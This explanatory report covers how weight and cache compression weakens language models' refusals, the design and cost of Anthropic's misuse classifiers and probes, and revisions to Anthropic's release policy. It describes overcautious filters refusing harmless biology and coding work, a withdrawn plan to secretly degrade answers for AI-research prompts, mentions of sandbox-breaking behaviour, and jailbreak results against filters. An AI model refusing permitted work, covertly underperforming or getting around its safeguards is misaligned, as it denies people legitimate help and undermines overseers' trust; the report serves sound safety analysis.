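A judge model can also understate the effect of compression. When Kaya started Qwen2.5-3B's reply with a few words of agreement, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original, according to the judge model's labels. With human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, partly because they included answers that had begun to comply before hitting the length limit. Kaya was the only human labeller, and the uncertainty range for the 19.4-point increase is 6 to 33 points.

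Kadadekar's count also depends on how the answers are labeled. The largest drop in refusals is 68 points with the original labels and 57 when a judge model labels the answers. The Q3_K_S version on the list of hidden dangers lost 13.6 points with the original labels, but no Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.2 with the judge's labels, so it would miss the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers and reports that all the hidden dangers stayed in the category. Nobody checked them against human labels.

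Kadadekar tested only single requests, whereas real users can argue, change the subject or build up trust over many messages. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested such conversations on two models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and concluded that they make the loss of refusals worse, but their figures don't clearly support this. At 4 bits, a Qwen model lost 75% of its refusals in conversations and 90% on single requests, while a Mistral model lost none in conversations and 15% on single requests.

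### Larger models and commercial hosts

Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion weights or more. Larger models have more redundancy, which could protect them. In *MOMAT* (2026), compression made attacks on a 7-billion-weight model succeed 3 to 4.4 points more often, while a 13-billion-weight model became slightly safer. This comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish a rule.

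The closest evidence on very large models comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested eleven models with up to 72 billion weights. They compressed the cache instead of the weights. The cache stores text the model has already processed, and in long conversations it can take up most of the memory. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals, while a 24-billion-weight Mistral model was safe. Larger models tolerated more compression, but Qwen2.5-72B still lost 98% of its refusals at 2 bits.

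Their most worrying result for commercial hosts came from an ordinary setting in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Storing the cache in one 8-bit format made a Qwen model comply with 30% of the harmful requests it had refused before. A more precise 8-bit format reduced this to 7%. An operator could turn on such a setting to fit more users on each chip without thinking of it as a change to the model.

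None of these experiments covers a closed model such as Claude or GPT, whose precision outsiders can't choose. Outside tests can sometimes detect that a host has altered an open-weight model, as they did with several Llama services in 2024, but detecting a change doesn't show whether the model refuses less.

Some developers of large open-weight models now compress their models themselves. Jokar finds that the leading 4-bit releases of 2025 and 2026 protect sensitive parts of the model from rounding, and that some developers simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. A developer that does its own compression can run its safety tests on the version people will use.

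### Putting the refusals back

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, try to repair a model after compression. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the compressed model.
2. Treat the original's answer as the better one in each pair, and train the compressed model to favour it.
3. Limit the changes to the weights that matter most for safety. The method estimates how much each weight affects the probability of an answer, and by default updates the top 60%.

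On a 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the repair cut the success rate of harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. The repair took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Updating only the top 20% of weights left the rate at 13.9%.

The starting figure matches the one for QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model as well as rounding its weights. The 8-bit QLoRA version was almost as bad, at 41.7%, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the loss of refusals. AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it shows the effect of compression more clearly. Chen and colleagues tested it with altered sampling settings, which weaken refusals even in the original model. Under one such setting, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time on the original, 42.4% on the AWQ version and 25.0% on the repaired one.

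That repair, Q-resafe, kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. If those were 60% of all weights, the default share, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight. A 70-billion-weight model would then need 98 gigabytes instead of 35, which would defeat much of the purpose of compressing it. Wee and colleagues criticize Q-resafe for this loss of efficiency. They instead build the protection into the compression, by making the compressed model more like the safety-trained version and less like the version before that training. For a 7-billion-weight model, this takes 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 22 for a similar method without the protection.

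Their version of Llama 3.1 8B, with both weights and intermediate values at 4 bits, scored 60.1% on the multiple-choice benchmark SafetyBench, against 57.5% for the best rival method and 62.6% for the original model. But a model that recognizes the safe option may still write a harmful answer. Agnihotri and colleagues saw no clear gap between safety and general ability in their multiple-choice tests, and found one only when Qwen3-4B wrote its own answers. A repaired model therefore needs the same direct refusal tests as an unrepaired one.

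### Who answers for the copy

A developer's safety results describe the version it tested. When someone else compresses the model to fit in limited memory, the copy can fall short of those results, and the developer may never learn that it exists. The developer can't test every copy, and Kaya's results suggest that testing one 4-bit version is a poor guide to how another will behave. But it knows that most people who run the model on a laptop will use a 4-bit version. It could release and test a few of its own, or publish its test prompts with the original's refusal rates so that others can compare.

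A commercial host has a much weaker excuse. It chooses the precision, knows what it is running and charges for the result. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) argues that "deployment configuration belongs inside the safety envelope", which would make testing the compressed version part of the host's job. The test is also cheap. Kadadekar's safety runs and judge labels for all 51 versions took about 50 hours of GPU time, roughly one hour each, and the rented GPU for the largest models cost 77 cents an hour. A larger model would cost more, but the host already has the hardware to run it.

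People who run a model at home are harder to cover. Someone who wants harmful answers can remove the safety training directly, as Kaya notes, so weaker refusals in a 4-bit copy help them little. The copy is a bigger problem for a small company that uses it for a customer chatbot and relies on the safety results published for the original. The company is responsible for its chatbot, but the uploader is better placed to test the copy once for everyone and could list its refusal rate beside the file size.

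## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: what a safety filter costs to run

A model trained to refuse certain requests can still answer them if someone has compressed its weights or a user finds the right prompt. Anthropic therefore runs a separate model, called a *misuse classifier*, alongside several of its Claude models. The classifier reads users' requests and Claude's answers and blocks those on dangerous subjects, such as how to make chemical weapons.

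The filter uses computing power on every message, although nearly all are harmless. It can also delay the answer, and it refuses some harmless requests, often from people whose work resembles the misuse it was trained to detect. Within about a year, Anthropic cut the computing power the filter uses from almost a quarter of what the model itself uses to roughly 1%, but false refusals have been harder to reduce.

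### From prototype to usable filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds the filter. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what Claude may discuss (school chemistry) and what it may not (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model generates many example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifier to tell them apart. In the early versions, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer.

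Anthropic adapted the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and offered outsiders up to $15,000 to defeat them. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the work, reports that it also took a lot of computing power.

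For the next version, Sharma and colleagues switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, lengthened the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds for blocking. They first capped false refusals (on one set of ordinary conversations, at most half a percentage point more than without the filter) and then chose the most protective thresholds within those limits. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the filter cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

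With a filter that covered only chemical weapons, refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. With a different constitution, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate seems to depend a lot on what the filter covers.

The filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, all of which the classifiers had to read again. Haiku then cost 80 cents per million tokens read, while Sonnet cost $3 per million read and $15 per million written. The added cost is therefore about

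$\frac{(19{,}323 + 607) \times 0.80}{19{,}323 \times 3 + 607 \times 15} \approx 24\%$

Almost all of it comes from reading the input a second time, because the input is about 32 times as long as the answer.

If a filter waited for the whole answer, the user would see nothing until it was finished. At an assumed but ordinary speed of 60 tokens a second, a 600-token answer would take ten seconds. Anthropic's output classifier instead scores the text after every token, predicting whether the full answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the score gets too high. The user can start reading immediately, but some harmful text may appear before the answer is stopped, as happened in 1.17% of the jailbreak tests. During the bounty programme, a software fault also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired.

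In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a filtered model for a week. Four people got past the filter on all eight test questions, one of them with a method Anthropic considered universal.

### Making the filter cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a three-step redesign of the filter. The first step replaced two classifiers, one that saw only the request and one that saw only the answer, with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer in the context of the request. Separate classifiers can miss harm that becomes clear when the request and answer are read together. The change raised the compute needed to run the filter by half, because a larger classifier now had to read the answers.

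The second step was to split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to one roughly three times its size. The first stage can afford to be oversensitive, because its mistakes lead to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first stage costs *c*₁ as a share of the model's own compute, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, the filter adds

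$c_1 + f \times c_2$

If the first stage adds 1% to running costs and sends 5% of traffic to a second stage that costs 25%, the filter adds 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25% in total. Running the second stage on all traffic would add 25%. When *f*, the fraction of traffic sent to the second stage, is small, the first stage accounts for most of the filter's cost. In Anthropic's version, it accounted for about 77%.

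The third step eliminated almost all of the first stage's extra computation. Claude already produces internal values called *activations* as it processes text. A *linear probe* multiplies these values by learned weights and adds them up to get a suspicion score, so no second model has to read the text. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-weight version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. If the first stage's computation is counted as zero, the total in the example above drops from 2.25% to 1.25%.

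The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it can't replace them entirely, but it makes different mistakes. The final system combines the two scores for the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the second stage, giving the probe slightly more weight.

| Design | Computing cost (older filter = 100) | Share of traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
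|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

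If the older filter added about 24% to the cost of running the model, 3.5% of that is 0.8%. This fits the figure of roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Opus 4.0 was an expensive model, so the same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheap one. Staging also accounts for less of the saving than the table suggests, because the updated second-stage classifier, used alone, already cost a third as much as the exchange classifier. Adding the cheap first stage cut the cost by a further factor of only about 1.8.

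The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares figures from different tests. Cunningham and colleagues put the older design's rate at 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the improvement about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, which took more compute to run. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in which the filter scored live traffic in the background. That figure counts everything the filter flagged, so the rate for harmless requests alone may be a little lower.

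The evidence that the final system protects better than the older filter is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. At the older filter's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but by chance they would have found one or none about one time in nine. Still, the final system doesn't appear to protect any less well, which is impressive given how much less it costs.

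### Small percentages of very large numbers

A filter with a false-refusal rate of 0.4% would stop 400,000 of 100 million harmless requests a day, and one with a rate of 0.05% would stop 50,000. If another 1,000 requests a day were dangerous and the filter caught 95% of them, about 98% of the requests it stopped would be harmless, even at the lower rate.

The false refusals are also concentrated among certain users. Sharma and colleagues found that they rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In a test of biological sequences, *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with all of them. Either a filter or the model's own training could have caused Sonnet's refusals, but in both cases a biologist would get no help with the harmless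 sequences it refused.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz also reports that the safeguards are the only difference.

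Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a classifier, which decides whether to block it. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests. The filter fired consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and the card gives no separate scores for it. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits in 98% of trials on a version of the Firefox browser. A Fable customer pays for the same weights but can't use them for this, a gap that Anthropic created on purpose and discloses.

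Anthropic grants exemptions in two ways. It vets people and organizations for direct access to Mythos, starting with the life sciences in version 5.1 and adding cybersecurity later. It also exempts a particular task, which is scanning code for vulnerabilities and suggesting patches for a person to review. Any company on its Enterprise plan can do this with Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1.

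For everyone else, coverage depends on the subject and the model. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers that work more typical of attackers. Its filters trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking. Sonnet 5's safeguards miss some requests about compiled programs that Anthropic's policy forbids. A wider filter would catch more of them, but it would also refuse more harmless work and use more compute, because more exchanges would reach the second stage. If a fifth of the traffic in the earlier example reached that stage, the total would rise from 2.25% to 6%.

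OpenAI also matches its checks to the kind of traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys these filters, describes a two-stage system that checks all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. For its later Astra model, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, but only where the model uses tools. OpenAI notes that even this limited monitoring takes significant computing power.

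Some misuse is discovered only after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists analysis of past patterns of misuse among the model's defences. This analysis can reveal a campaign spread over many innocent-looking requests, but it can't undo the answers already given. It also requires stored conversations, which is presumably one reason Fable's users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

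### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the "safety margin". A wider margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request or a minor jailbreak will get through to something harmful. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

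Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, explains that the company tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. The filters blocked almost everything in biology, so biologists mostly got an older model while programmers and lawyers got early access to the new one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later estimated that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

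The launch post reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That rate is very different from the 0.05% of requests in the earlier paper, even allowing for the many requests a session can contain. The earlier filter guarded a weaker model and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system switched to the older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples were already spreading online and that the filters appeared quite sensitive. Anthropic replied that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, and that Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos in the other 95% of sessions.

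Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the compromise on the grounds that Anthropic was never going to offer everyone an unfiltered Mythos, so users who get Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have gotten it all the time. This is persuasive for someone with a mix of everyday tasks, but it doesn't help a virologist, whose work requests may all be among the 5% that go to Opus.

Outside testers encountered the filters much more often than one would expect from the launch figure. On Agents' Last Exam, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable answered itself, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over all the tasks, Opus answered about 15% of them. The article argues that no single score can show how good Fable is, because a test without the filters measures a version the public can't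 use, and a test with them goes out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

The angriest reaction was to a restriction that users would not have seen. Fable 5's system card disclosed that Anthropic planned to make answers subtly worse when a prompt seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, and that this "will not be visible to the user". Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Understanding AI, called the plan "appalling". Critics objected that it would undermine academic research and benchmarking, and that nobody could know whether a poor answer was the model's best. Anthropic gave in the day after the launch and now switches these users to Opus openly, so they at least know they are getting something less than Fable.

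Reducing the false refusals took longer, and Anthropic at first increased them. In late June, the company trained a new classifier after the US government restricted the model in response to a reported way around its cybersecurity filter. The classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

In August a rewritten constitution and new training data cut the biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly got through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and pointed people doing that work to vetted access.

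Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers just as strong.

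## Anthropic's release policy: safety standards revised and releases delayed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections a model needs before the company trains or releases it. The first version dates from September 2023, and the company had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect. Anthropic writes the standard it has to meet, so a release can comply either because the protections were ready or because the company had changed the requirement.

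### The 2023 rules

The policy deals only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication.

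Each level required two kinds of protection. Containment measures protected the weights from theft and had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model of that level. At ASL-3, criminals and other non-state attackers had to be unlikely to steal the weights, and governments had to be unable to steal them without significant expense. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. World-class experts had to attack the protected model and fail to get information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. If the protections were late, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release, and to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause or delay.

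To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic stated in a footnote to the policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make a dangerous Claude model acceptable. It could loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but only after consulting governments.

### A sixfold buffer

A model keeps improving during training, and thorough tests take time, so a test that triggers exactly at the danger point may come too late. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute* between the trigger and the danger point. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, to catch gains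 from fine-tuning and new tools.

Suppose that the test triggers at 100 units of effective compute and the danger point is at 600. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, just too early to trigger anything, and tests it again at 396. The second test triggers, and the margin left is

$\frac{600}{396} \approx \frac{6}{4} = 1.5$

Effective compute can then still grow by half while the testers finish their work. With only a threefold buffer, the danger point would be at 300, and the model would pass it before the second test. The scheme works only if the buffer is larger than the interval between tests.

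In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

- The latest tests were three days late.
- Testers had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts.
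- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a delay of three days. The missing buffer is more serious, because Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. In that domain, nobody could say whether the factor was six or three. Leaving out extra attempts makes this worse, since a model that scores below its real ability seems further from the danger point than it is. (On ARC-AGI-1, extra attempts were worth almost 12 points to o3.)

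In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic noted the problem with the buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. But a fixed interval covers more progress when development speeds up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six months bring about as much progress as twelve did before.

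### A footnote changed eight days before a release

Anthropic missed its safety standard in 2024 and later acknowledged this. In May 2025 it changed the standard shortly before having to meet it, amending a footnote on 14 May about whom the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, which it activated after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

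The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled people with access to Anthropic's systems whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone or an unskilled one working for a foreign government. Anthropic's summary calls this "a minor revision" and refers readers to a changelog.

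The new wording can reasonably be defended. An employee who needs the weights for work is much harder to stop than an outsider, and Anthropic had already accepted in its 2023 policy that a government might succeed if it spent enough. The timing is harder to defend. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's security already met the old wording. If it did, the company had little reason to change the wording eight days before the release. If it didn't, Opus 4 would have missed the standard without the amendment.

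Critics also noticed at the time that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, before training an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained no such tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that Anthropic had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The company later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both replies are fair but incomplete. Anthropic's main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed, and readers could find the change only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

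Anthropic dropped this promise seven months before it would have applied, so it technically never broke it. The same is true of the security footnote, though the margin was only eight days. A waiver would have kept the requirement in force and recorded the shortfall. When a company amends the requirement instead, it has no shortfall to record and no deadline for closing one, and it can truthfully report that it complied.

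### The 2026 rewrite

By February 2026, test results had become less clear. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a cautious response to an unclear result, since crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis.

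Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that under the first policy this meant pausing if adequate measures weren't ready in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and about the second list it states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Three of the thresholds show how far apart the lists are:

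| A model that could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, with filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
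| help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than any past catastrophe | Apply the same protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Protections that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to break |
| compress two years of AI progress into one | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment checks and published risk reports | A strong argument that no user, leading state or insider will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |

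In the first row of the table, Anthropic's plan nearly matches what it recommends, and it expects to keep meeting both. In later rows, it plans to do less than it believes would keep the risk low. Anthropic could therefore release a very dangerous model with weaker security than it recommends and still follow its policy.

Anthropic cited a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies determine how fast the field moves, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The total risk could then rise. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

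This is a serious argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 footnote. The footnote was about how to measure the danger of Anthropic's own model, while the new argument is about the combined danger of everyone's models, so the two don't quite contradict each other. In practice, though, Anthropic now treats a rival's carelessness as a reason not to stop, which the old policy accepted only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Changing a rule well before it applies is more honest than changing it the week before, but it also means that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause without ever having had to make a serious sacrifice to keep it.

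The new policy relies more on public reporting. Anthropic has to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grade its progress in public. It also has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. How much this constrains Anthropic depends on how demanding the goals are. In April 2026, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects.

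### Paused releases and a late start

The April update also spelled out that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had done so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for new laws on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps toward following them. Some news reports ran these measures together, but they are separate decisions:

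- **Releases.** Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until its misuse classifiers improve, in Amodei's words quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This has pushed back some launches, and it has no end date.
- **Internal use.** The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
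- **Training.** It moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.
- **Staff.** Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports.

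The release pause is the best evidence that Anthropic enforces a safety margin. In June it released Fable 5 with overcautious biology filters rather than wait for better ones, but in November it found its classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" and held those models back. The pause delayed revenue from them, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the training delay. A safety margin should work this way, with the company stopping before anything goes wrong. Anthropic delayed training partly to make the weights harder to steal, a step the 2023 policy had required before training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

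Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay uses up almost a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or about an eighth of a twelve-month lead. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

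Some facts weaken the case. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Fable and Mythos, and that the models already on sale will stay on sale. Amodei's sentence about the classifiers gives no figure for the standard they missed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them.

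### Six weeks, or two to three days

The AI Futures Project published a reply the day after the announcement. The non-profit, known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction, but reported that in the group's model the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

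Even so, only about 5–7% of the 42 days counts as a real delay in the model. The main reason is presumably that research continues. If Anthropic's researchers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the AI system they start training in January will be better than the one they would have started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop the next ones. If the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the group's model predicts full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 14-day wait can have a larger effect than the six-week training delay because it applies to every new model, whereas the training delay happens once. Amodei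 has proposed a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the group expects to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

The 2-to-3-day estimate comes from a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions, but its direction seems right. It is a strong argument against the idea that the training delay gives the world time to prepare. It is less relevant to whether Anthropic is keeping a safety margin on this model, which depends on whether the security work is finished before the weights exist. The delay lets a hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven person-years of work before training starts instead of during it.

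The two sides also disagree about what would be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. His proposal is close to the rule Anthropic set itself in 2023 and gave up in February 2026, but would bind every frontier company. This fits Anthropic's stated reason for rewriting its policy, a collective action problem that a law would solve.

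### OpenAI's clause on its rivals

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity can go on sale only when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

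The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must remain stronger than that developer's.

Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning in a 2023 footnote and moved toward it in its 2026 rewrite. OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect. It applies only after a rival has done something outsiders can see, and OpenAI must disclose that it is using the clause, whereas Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise in advance. But OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so it could accept weaker safeguards without ever invoking the clause. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers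 raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

### Who can check

Outsiders can see whether Anthropic starts selling a new frontier model, and they can test its filters by attacking them or by counting the harmless requests the filters refuse. They cannot see when a training run starts, how well the company protects its weights, or how far the unreleased classifiers fell short.

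Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI has promised similar access. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company gives evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

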